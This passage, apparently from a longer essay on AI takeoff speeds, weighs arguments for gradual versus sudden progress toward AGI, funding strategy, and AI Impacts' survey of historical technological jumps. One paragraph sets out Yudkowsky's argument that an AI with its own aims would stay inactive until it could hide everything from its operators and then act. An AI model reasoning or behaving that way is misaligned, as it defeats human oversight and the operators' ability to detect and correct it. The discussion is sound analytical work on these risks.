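Another objection is that growth depends on more than ideas. Farmers may not buy a better seed, and then yields stagnate however good the research was. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore measured ideas by patents in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using 45 years of records on American firms. They found that patents per unit of research spending had risen on average, while firms' growth, adjusted for patents, had declined. Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50 per cent since 1977, though the data varied enough that the increase might not be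 real. The number of "breakthrough" patents (those unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones) per dollar had tripled.

Patents are a flawed measure too. The same study found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen, which could mean that markets now reward good inventions less or that the inventions are worth less. The two explanations imply different advice for a funder. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is more researchers, including AI ones. If Fort and colleagues are right, extra researchers would produce many inventions that do little for the economy.

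Falling returns within one technology do not rule out a jump to another. Guzey and colleagues observed that economists writing a century earlier would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that transistors would make them all obsolete. Bloom and colleagues accepted that new fields might offset falling returns in old ones, and used economy-wide productivity to show that they had not. But by that measure, American technology got worse between 1973 and 1982. A catastrophist can accept every figure for chips and still expect the next large gain to come from a different technology.

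### What a funder would do

A funder who accepts the continuous view can raise the budget in stages, check what the last increase achieved, and stop when the next gain is not worth its cost. A long-term plan also has to allow for rising costs. If AI research follows the pattern of computer chips, research effort must double about every ten years to keep the same percentage growth.

If jumps are lucky finds, the same policy would shut down good projects. Suppose a funder thinks a project is equally likely to be in world B or hopeless. After ten years without a result, the chance that it is in world B is still 27 per cent, and one success would match a decade of average progress in world A. With doubled effort, ten years without a result are stronger evidence against the project and leave only a 12 per cent chance. A sensible funder would spread money over many independent projects and decide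 in advance how long a run of failure to tolerate.

If progress depends on crossing a threshold, a funder who stops short of it does worse than one who never starts. A funder should therefore either pay for all the work needed to reach the threshold or stay out, and should spend something early on finding out how much work that is. The builders of the atomic bomb could use physics to work out how much enriched uranium they needed before they had it, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for estimating how much work remains before AGI.

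If insight is the bottleneck, hiring more people helps little. The money would do more good supporting a few exceptional people, or several small teams working independently on different approaches.

Someone who wants to slow AI down faces the same uncertainty. In world A, halving effort visibly halves progress. In world B, halving effort cuts the chance of a jump within five years from 39 per cent to 22 per cent, and a few years without a jump would not show that the policy had worked. If a threshold is close, the cut may delay the jump only slightly, and if one small group holds the missing insight, cutting everyone else's budget may not delay it at all.

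Funders of safety research have to decide when to spend as well as how much. Those who expect gradual progress can hold some money back until they can see from weaker systems which problems are real, but those who expect a jump cannot wait. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mentions, as one consolation of a jump, that the single group with the first AI to make it would control the whole process and could do everything right without lobbying a government. Funders who expect a jump therefore have a strong reason to get their results to the few teams that might cause one, even without knowing which team will.

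## The argument that a weaker version usually comes first

Gradualists expect steady returns to effort mainly because of an argument that Christiano made in *Takeoff speeds*. It has three premises:

1. For most things that people want to make, a slightly worse version is easier to work out.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as good.
3. Many people are trying to make the thing.

If all three hold, someone will build the worse version before anyone builds the better one, even if nobody plans it that way. The worse version becomes feasible earlier, and when enough people are looking for anything profitable, one of them will build it.

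Christiano also put the argument in terms of money. Suppose a company can raise enough to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, and then collected "6 months of absurd profits". A rival could also have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, and used it to take the company's assets. In 2021 he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, telling Yudkowsky that if an AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then an AI that could do it in a month existed years earlier and would have reached superintelligence first.

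### How effort makes progress smoother

Christiano supported the argument with his two beliefs about effort, each of which gives some reason on its own to expect smooth progress. If useful things generally take a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology, a single idea can't advance a project very far. If bigger rewards attract more people, which he considered a slightly weaker fact about sociology, those people will have made the easy gains before a newcomer arrives.

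An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose performance on a problem rises by 10 points whenever the total work ever done on it doubles. A hobbyist has done 5 person-years of work when a company assigns 15 people to the problem for two years. The total rises to 35 person-years, which is 2.8 doublings, so performance jumps by 28 points. If the same team instead spends two years on a problem that has already received 5,000 person-years of work, performance rises by 0.09 points. To produce a 28-point jump there, the company would need to add 30,000 person-years.

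This is roughly how Christiano explained AlphaGo. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that such jumps happen when a field's best results start coming from a large laboratory instead of individual programmers, and that even then the jump is worth only a few years of progress. He expected it to be easier to improve things people had spent little on. Having many researchers in a field therefore makes progress more dependable but each extra researcher less productive, so a funder who wants an outsized return should look where few others are working.

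The example assumes that no single insight outweighs everything else. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took Christiano's side on this point, argued from history that such insights are very rare. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), he said that the ideas found so far, including those in computer science, are not so lumpy that the law of large numbers fails when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected wild acceleration once AI helps to improve AI, but he thought a huge algorithmic leap at exactly the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

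### The prediction that machine learning will get less jumpy

If progress becomes smoother as more people work on a problem, the jumps in machine learning should shrink as the field gains people and money. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped as much as quadrupling the computing power. He meant an innovation that took little work to find compared with the work already done on the problem. In machine translation, an established field, he would already be surprised if somebody matched the best existing results with a tenth of the computing power for training. If DeepMind matched the results of Google Brain, another Google laboratory, that efficiently within the next year, he would count it as significant evidence against his view.

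Recent history did not fit Christiano's view especially well. In 2017 a small group at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, and tested it on translation. Christiano read their results as a saving in computing power of about 100-fold for English to German and 10-fold for English to French. He admitted that the 100-fold saving surprised him, and that both it and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, were evidence against his view. But he said that there were many other data points and that the jumps were getting smaller. The transformer was a smaller advance than AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the boom in deep learning, though two cases can't establish much of a trend.

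Yudkowsky expected more advances as large as the transformer, and thought AGI would take at least one more big insight, maybe two to four. He also doubted that computing power was the right measure, because old techniques eventually stop improving, and a new one may then do things the old one could not do at any affordable scale. Christiano saw a different problem with the test, which was that no tracked benchmark might jump, but somebody would produce an application nobody had thought to measure. Christiano would say it wasn't very valuable, and Yudkowsky would say it looked like a preview of AGI.

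They also looked for signs outside the benchmarks. Yudkowsky suggested that an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would support his view if it came before AI had contributed much to economic growth. Christiano put the chance of such a proof coming before world output was growing at a sustained 7 per cent a year at about one in three. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40 to 65 per cent, depending on how much time was left. These forecasts are for slightly different events, but Yudkowsky's is at most about twice Christiano's, so a proof that comes before rapid growth would be only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

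### Whether the weaker version comes early enough

Yudkowsky barely disputes that a worse version is easier to make, but he objects that it may come only an hour before the better one. The premise establishes which version comes first, but not how long before the other, so Christiano has to estimate the gap from the pace of improvement. He asked how long AI would take to become twice as useful once its output in some field matched people's. He guessed about a year, because AI would still be improving at roughly its present rate. If research sped up sharply before that point, the gap would be shorter.

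Some AI systems don't work at all until their developers learn one trick. Yudkowsky's example was batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network so that it trains reliably. Christiano agreed that this happens "all the time for individual AI projects", but said it doesn't happen to projects at the frontier, whose developers have already found the easy improvements. The catastrophist's argument therefore depends on a trick that none of the leading laboratories has found.

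### Whether the weaker version is nearly as valuable

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* uses the first non-stop transatlantic flight as an example of a threshold, because an aircraft that runs out of fuel halfway is no use for crossing the ocean. By the time aircraft had the range, they were much faster than ships, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped. If the Wright brothers' aircraft could have made the trip in 1903, it would not have beaten the ships by much.

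But aircraft that couldn't cross the ocean were still useful for other things, and their buyers helped pay for longer range. A weaker form of Christiano's premise still holds here. The worse version has to do some job that people will pay for, but it doesn't have to do the same job nearly as well. People could have predicted the crossing from the trend in aircraft range, though not from crossing times.

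Yudkowsky also cited Amazon and Bitcoin. He knew of no company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of its market value. Nor did anyone launch a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These are weaker counterexamples than they look, because online marketplaces and currencies become more useful as more people use them, so a winner can pull far ahead of an almost identical rival. This is a good reason to expect one company to take most of the profit, but it gives little reason to expect the technology itself to arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement.

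His point about regulation is stronger. He argued that modern economies reject small improvements and reward only those large enough to get around the rules. E-gold, an early digital currency, was already illegal, so there was no point in making a version that was 10 per cent better, and somebody had to invent Bitcoin instead. Similarly, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years. Christiano replied that there was plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. But he conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day became willing. Rules that block gradual use can therefore make a later jump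 more likely.

An AI with aims of its own might change its behaviour abruptly once it can avoid detection. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing, since they would catch it, while one that can hide everything has good reason to act. A small difference in capability may therefore produce a large difference in behaviour. Christiano's argument is about what people will pay for, so it gives little reason to rule out this kind of jump.

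### Secrets

Yudkowsky's sharpest criticism was of the premise that many people are trying. He called Christiano's picture of AI research "perfectly anti-Thielian", after the investor Peter Thiel, who tells founders in *Zero to One* to look for secrets, meaning important truths that people could discover but few yet know. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano has to rule out anyone spending $1 billion on computing power for the key path to AGI before someone else has spent $100 million on it. For that, many powerful groups would have to know the path, know that it will pay, and be free to act as soon as it does. Yudkowsky compared this to a world where vaccine factories stood ready before Covid because investors had already worked out what they would be worth.

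Heavy spending on a field as a whole doesn't rule out secrets. Other companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but Yudkowsky said that no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computing power was trying to build anything like it. Whether AlphaGo came out of a crowded field or a nearly empty one depends on whether the field is software or Go programs. A gradualist who defines the field only after a jump can explain away any jump. Christiano's forecast about machine translation is better in this respect because he named the field beforehand.

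Christiano did not deny that secrets exist, but he thought small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work, and even more rarely where the stakes are high. Thiel's own investments give Christiano's view some support. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed that Thiel had done phenomenally well financially, but that none of the companies he had backed that had big plans for physical technology seemed to have come close to fulfilling them. On the other side, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* mentions Elon Musk's successes with PayPal, SpaceX and Tesla, which would be a surprising run of luck if there were no secrets to find. Both are anecdotes about famous investors and founders, so neither helps much in estimating how common secrets are.

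Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that even in a perfectly efficient market, people can be surprised by facts about physics that nobody has discovered. When many people are competing, somebody will probably take every widely known opportunity, but they may all miss the most important one because it depends on something they don't yet know.

### Two readings of the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky saw the Wright brothers as a clear case of people who knew a secret. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had called heavier-than-air flight impractical. The brothers concentrated on stability, built a wind tunnel, and flew an engineless machine like a kite to learn to control it without getting killed. Their powered aircraft then flew, and nothing like it had flown before. Yudkowsky thought no grand story about the history of travel would have predicted it.

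In Christiano and colleagues, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at Open Philanthropy, gave Christiano's reading of the Wright brothers' invention. The first aircraft was a poor prototype, and aircraft made a big difference to travel only after decades of investment and research. Christiano expects smooth progress in the things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and almost nobody in 1903 was competing to fly higher. The brothers also captured little of the value of their invention. If rewards attract workers, it is no surprise that so few people were working on aircraft and that two of them could get so far ahead.

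Both readings are right about aviation, but they differ on which event in AI corresponds to the first flight. Christiano thinks it was something like AlexNet, and that AGI will be more like the airliner, the product of a huge industry. Yudkowsky thinks it will come when somebody builds the first AGI. Bensinger added that the quality of a first version depends on the physics of the particular technology, so the weakness of early aircraft is little evidence that early AGI will be weak.

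The returns to spending on AI depend on whether the field has already had its equivalent of the first powered flight in 1903. Before then, doubling the budgets of railways and shipping lines would have brought flight no closer. Afterwards, a growing industry could turn investment into better aircraft fairly dependably. If Christiano is right, AI is already in the later period. If Yudkowsky is right, much of today's spending on AI may be like the earlier spending on railways, and bring the breakthrough no closer.

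### Steve Jobs's missing successor

Yudkowsky also tested gradualism against examples of human talent. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs reportedly searched for a successor with 90 per cent of his taste in design and could not find one, even though he could offer almost any sum. Another founder told Yudkowsky that he would pay $100 million for someone who could do 80 per cent of what he did. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. He spent years writing essays in the belief that many young people must be nearly like him and need only some hints, and he judged that the plan had largely failed.

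There are billions of people with brains of much the same design, and there will be far fewer AGI projects. Yudkowsky argued that if even Jobs had no near equal, we should not expect the leading AGI project to have one. He thought a gradualist who didn't already know the outcome would have predicted that Jobs would easily find a successor.

The evidence about Jobs is thin. When another participant asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a conversation. Shulman accepted the story but thought ordinary statistics explained it. Abilities follow known distributions, with few people at the extremes and very few who are extreme in several ways at once. If a successor had to be in the top 0.1% of people at each of three unrelated skills, only about eight people in the world would qualify. If the top 1% were good enough, about 8,000 would. Markets then magnify the differences,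 because the best managers end up running the largest companies, where each good decision is worth more. From the same kind of data, Shulman expected the leaders in a technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers.

Christiano thought that people were a poor comparison. He expected future technologies to improve as past technologies had, and saw no conflict between that and large differences in human ability. Yudkowsky suspected him of applying gradualism only where he already knew that things had been gradual. That is a fair worry about gradualism as a general outlook, but Christiano's three premises don't apply to Steve Jobs, because nobody was designing him and so nobody could have built a slightly worse version first.

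The example is more useful as a warning to funders who think insight is the bottleneck, because even unlimited money may not buy a close substitute for one unusual person.

### When effort itself jumps

Christiano's argument is strongest in an industry where each improvement has buyers and several groups already know which approach to pursue. Funding also has to grow gradually. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected trillions before the end. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. In the invented example, where each doubling adds 10 points, that would raise performance by about 35 points in one year without any new insight.

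He also gave a reason to expect fewer such surges as AI grows. A laboratory can easily use 100 times more computing power when that costs $1 million. Doing so is harder at $100 million, and at $10 billion he expected it only for the most important tasks.

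## The arguments that human-level AI would arrive as a jump

Christiano's argument covers technology in general, so a catastrophist can accept it for batteries and ships and still think that AGI will be an exception. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for this exception. Single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress have been rare, so it started from a low base rate for such jumps, then asked whether each argument gave a reason to expect one from AGI in particular. The most debated of these arguments is about apes.

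### The jump from apes to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Animals had already been evolving for roughly 500 million years, but only the human line built cities and spacecraft. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, followed the same proportions, about one year would separate a chimp-level AI from a human-level one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes this comparison but admits that it is forced. A chimp-level AI would add little to the world economy, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff even by Christiano's definition.

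Chimps have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimps. The first increase produced a cleverer primate, while the second produced a species that took over the planet. OpenAI made GPT-3 about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could make several increases of that size with modest results before one produces a large jump in ability. Returns to computing power before the jump would then be a poor guide to returns at the jump. Afterwards, progress might need little extra hardware, since people got from stone tools to nuclear power stations with much the same brains.

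AI Impacts doubted that hardware alone could cause a jump. If adding hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they got close to AGI, and would have little left to add.

Christiano replied instead that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology. A chimp's survival depends on other things, so simple changes that would have made chimps much better at technology might not have spread. Passing on knowledge also helps the group far more than the individual who does it, and natural selection acts mostly on individuals. Once such skills began to give individuals an advantage, they improved quickly. AI developers want useful machines from the start, so Christiano expects them to make these gains along the way. Alexander compares evolution to a company that improves its products for years without setting up a sales department.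 Its sales jump when the boss finally notices the omission, but few companies would make that mistake.

If Christiano is right, someone could build an AI with a chimp-sized brain that does human work only somewhat worse than people do. He has suggested that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, might do science better than people.

Culture may explain much of the gap. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that in other species almost everything an animal learns dies with it, leaving only genes to pass information on. Human ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but this mattered little until culture let each generation build on what the last had learned. A large amount of unused learning ability then became useful all at once. Another posting of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*,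 estimates this hidden advantage at a factor of about a billion and finds it implausible that AI research has a similar unused advantage, since language models already learn from the written record of human culture.

One critic pointed out that many animals learn from each other, yet only humans went on to advance rapidly. Culture may therefore have its own threshold, which Pope's account leaves unexplained. Lukas Gloor (2019) suggested a possible threshold in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*. He imagined copying his 12-year-old self into a computer and giving the copies 1,000 years to read the whole internet. He thought they would probably produce nothing of value, but that copies of his 19-year-old self might produce a great deal, because they would be better at telling good ideas from bad and at planning their own learning. An AI just past that point could teach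 itself far more than one just short of it. Gloor called parts of this highly speculative and claimed only that a sudden change somewhere between 12 and 19 was plausible.

### Whether AI developers could repeat evolution's oversight

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but "far from fully convincing". The reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, to which Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs, to which he gave 30 per cent. A commenter calculated that these estimates left the reply with only about a 15 per cent chance of holding. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he trusted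 each further layer of argument less. Other commenters doubted that the first claim was the right one to test.

On the first claim, Ngo considered why chimps have so little culture. Evolution may never have selected for it directly, as Christiano's reply requires, or culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first to get it wrong is, on average, the tenth. At 95 per cent it is the twentieth, and at 99 per cent the hundredth. A small, steady improvement in copying can therefore sharply increase how long knowledge survives, even if animals are bred for culture all along. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills a species can keep might still grow smoothly.

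Ngo's doubts about the second claim are more damaging, because they concern AI researchers directly. The field wrote off neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspected that nobody would have predicted the benefits of culture for chimps without seeing an example. Developers also shape a neural network's abilities only indirectly, through an automatic training process, and they may not know how to make that process produce the ability they want. Training could therefore miss something simple and valuable for much the same reasons that evolution did.

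Another critic, who writes as tristanm, made a related point in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*. Nobody can measure general intelligence well, so developers train AI for substitutes such as game scores, much as evolution selected for survival. tristanm also argues that evolution changes organisms only a little at a time, so its rapid progress towards humans suggests that some small changes bring very large gains. Someone aiming directly for intelligence would be more likely to find those changes, since they improve it fastest. One reader replied that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence only very late, in which case the earlier slow progress isn't evidence of how hard intelligence was to improve.

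Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's comparison of human and evolutionary mistakes was beside the point. By analogy, a physics student who later needs abstract algebra will learn it unusually fast. The student's ability in algebra seems to jump, but only because the student was studying something else until then. Shah thought it mattered whether developers would select for intelligence, and that even clumsy developers would do so if they kept judging their systems by how useful they are.

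Shah's point applies to abilities that make a system noticeably more useful while they are still weak. It applies less well to an ability that is useless until it is nearly complete, and we can't tell from a single example in natural history whether AI has any abilities like that. Alexander was persuaded that the comparison with chimps deserves little weight, which seems right.

Ngo also considered whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, growth in one smooths out irregular progress in the other. If they are complements, an insight adds more when there is more computing power to use it with. Suppose computing power gives a system 100 points and an insight adds 20. Once computing power provides 200 points, the insight would still add 20 if the two are substitutes, but if they are complements it might raise the score by a fifth, adding 40.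 Ngo tentatively thought AI had moved from substitutes to complements. If so, the longer developers add hardware while overlooking an insight, the bigger the jump when they find it.

### One key algorithm

If general intelligence is simple, researchers may find it in a few steps, or even one. Because it is so valuable, each step should bring a huge gain. Some people suspect it is simple, either because evolution seems to have found it quickly or because Go requires thinking similar to that needed for much other intellectual work.

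AI Impacts pointed out that if intelligence depends on one key algorithm, the forecast depends on whether we already have it. Discovering a missing algorithm should cause a jump, but if deep learning is already the key algorithm, most of the remaining work is getting enough hardware to run it, which would normally bring steady progress. AI Impacts found the case for a jump weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are still rare. It said it would need strong reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

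Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, defends the first forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs more or less a single learning algorithm across about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, and they changed little between chimps and humans. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers with that one brain design, and a person can learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects future AI to be equally adaptable, so nobody will have to do separate research for each industry.

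Byrnes thinks an AI could learn to think as well and as fast as a person on something like one gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects it to need only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. The top of that range is equivalent to 15 people working for two years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He wouldn't rule out an AI going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week, in a single training run.

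Byrnes expects so little work at the end because most of the difficulty comes earlier. Language models gain a lot quickly by imitating human text, but it is unclear how they get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned games without human examples. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop such an AI from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing impressive work.

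Gradualists usually object that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare where large profits are at stake, but he gives wheeled suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, which appeared only in 2025, as examples. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and he thinks the core of intelligence could be like that.

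Commenters on the essay raised a stronger objection, that the new approach will have weaker versions too. Early ones may need a thousand times the computing power of a brain. In that case, somebody with a huge data centre would have a useful system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine a half-finished version with language models. One commenter added that evolution builds by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm would probably still do something useful. The algorithm might consist of 20 separate innovations, with a lot of work between the first impressive system and the last innovation. Another commenter replied that an engineer who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

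Byrnes accepted that the early versions of a new approach would work badly. But he thought the approach would seem impressive only once it did things that language models could not, and by then it would be nearly finished. If he is right, better language models will make the change look more sudden, because the new approach will have to achieve more before anyone notices it.

His comparison with AlphaZero supports a jump less than it first seems to. One commenter estimated that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times more computing power. Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability. A well-funded field could increase computing power 300-fold quickly, but people would notice the increase.

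Today's models are some evidence that a simple recipe can achieve a lot. The same commenter thought one could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, though getting from there to current systems took years of research. A simple core is therefore compatible with gradual progress, as in AI Impacts' second forecast. Byrnes no longer says that language models will plateau, and he acknowledged in early 2026 that he would not have guessed how capable they would become. He still thinks they can't build new ideas on top of other new ideas indefinitely. He doubts that millions of them, left in a sealed box for thousands of years with no new data, would invent science as people did. His theory is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any success short of that.

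Like Martin, Byrnes borrows Bostrom's idea that AI improves at a rate equal to effort divided by difficulty. People who expect language models themselves to take off think the difficulty will rise but effort will rise faster, because AI will do more of the research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to fall sharply when somebody finds the right algorithm, so that ordinary effort is enough for rapid progress. Until then, most spending on AI would improve language models without bringing superintelligence much closer. Afterwards, he thinks, the returns would be so high that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superintelligence, and monitoring the largest data centres would do little to control them.

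### New things that start high

The first example of any new technology is a jump in the number that exist. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, which was infinitely many years of progress by AI Impacts' usual measure, since there had been none before. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common but uninteresting. They would be more interesting if a new technology could also start at a high level on something that matters. Early aeroplanes didn't fly far or fast, but the first was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to start with an insect-sized one and work up. AGI would be an especially new kind of technology, so perhaps the first one will start high on some measure of great importance to society.

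AI Impacts replied that if the new measure were important, some broader and older measure would jump as well. For instance, an ability that could transform the economy would show up in how well people turn resources into profit, which they were trying to do long before computers. The argument therefore implies an ordinary discontinuity in an existing trend, and those are rare. Human beings also show that a general intelligence can work without being close to the best possible.

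This is a good reply to the claim that AGI is too new to compare with anything. But it can't rule out a jump, and AI Impacts admitted that it might not have looked properly at very broad measures. It does give forecasters a reason to watch how much useful work people get for their money, and to worry less about when a system first counts as AGI.

A related argument is that the developer of the first AGI could quickly copy it onto a huge number of machines. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused. The developer of a new audio player can copy it just as easily, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make the effects of a jump larger, but only if a jump has already happened.

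In a more promising version of the argument, steady technical progress can cross a threshold in value, as when boats improve gradually until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with a hypothetical in which a gun that fires at 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times more than one just short of that speed. If existing guns manage 100 metres per second, makers will be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. The speed of guns may then jump, but the price would also be far higher, so there may be no jump in value for money.

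On this account, effort builds up before the threshold because people can see the reward, and that effort uses up most of the gain. After they cross it, more speed is only slightly useful and returns fall back to normal. But this requires gun makers to know where the threshold is and what crossing it is worth. If nobody knows that an AI will become far more valuable at a certain level of ability, nobody will spend the extra money in advance, and the first developer to reach that level may get an enormous gain at an ordinary price. AI Impacts said it did not know how well supported its theory was.

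Human ability might be a threshold of this kind. An AI slightly worse than people might get no work, while one slightly better might get all of it. AI Impacts thought this unlikely because people's skills vary widely and the gap between people and machines differs from task to task.

### Uneven skills

Those differences between tasks lead to another argument for a jump. To replace a person completely, an AI has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time it can do the part that is hardest for AI, it may be far better than people at the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car that detects bicycles much better than any human driver but can't yet handle every road. Bicycle safety might improve suddenly once the cars can handle every road and become common.

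AI Impacts had two objections. First, if the argument were right, a jump should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare. Second, people can usually hand over part of a job before they hand over all of it. Drivers already let computers find the route, for example, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden improvement in navigation. Ngo similarly noted in a footnote that an animal has to be well-rounded to survive, whereas people can fill in for whatever an AI does badly.

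How much this smooths progress depends on whether the job can be divided. Suppose a job consists of many separate tasks, AI does its share in almost no time, and the worker spends the whole day on the remainder. Then:

*output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work done by AI)*

When AI does half of the work, output doubles. At 90 per cent it is ten times the original, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Partial automation therefore brings large gains long before AI can do all of the work. But once AI can do the last 1 per cent too, output no longer depends on how fast a person works. The increase from this last step could be larger than all the earlier ones, unless something else, such as the supply of materials or customers, limits it.

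Some jobs are harder to divide. A computer may react much faster than a person, but a human driver who is still steering can't use that speed. In such a job, improving the AI's best skills brings almost no return while its worst skill isn't good enough for the job. Work on the worst skill also brings little visible return until that skill is good enough. Then the years of work on the other skills become useful all at once.

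## How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts dismissed several arguments for a jump in AI, reasoning that large jumps have been rare in other technologies. That claim rests on its own study of past inventions. Grace (2020) reported the results and found that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts began by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead of their past trends. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on its website, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each suggestion they took up, the researchers looked for measures that people naturally care about and that had some historical record. If told that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, for example, they might have looked up the hooks' strength, their cost, and how many fish one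 hook could catch. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data, and about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

The researchers estimated the past trend at each new record by taking the average rate between the first and last records in whatever stretch seemed relevant, instead of fitting a line through every point. If the shape of the data was ambiguous, they leaned towards exponential growth. A record could count as a jump only if at least two others came before it, because with fewer there was no trend to compare it with.

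This calculation alone produces some silly results, which the "robust" label is meant to exclude. Columbus's second voyage was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speed. AI Impacts attributes this to noise, the crew's experience, and the second voyage aiming for a destination that the first had reached by accident. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear more than a thousand years early, but this may only be because nobody recorded the machines before them.

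### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 advances at least ten years ahead of their trends. These came from 63 events, because a single event can affect several trends. Most were not very surprising, because the earlier records were noisy or sparse. Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
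|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
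| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-based ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one of these jumps. In any given year, the average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of one. But the jumps were so large that they accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend, and 38 per cent in trends with at least one jump. Forecasters can nearly always ignore the possibility of a jump when predicting next year's progress, but not when predicting progress over centuries.

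These figures describe technologies that people nominated because they seemed to have jumped. AI Impacts therefore treats the figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. An ordinary trend probably jumps less often, but the study can't show how much less. The true rate could still be higher than the bound, because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

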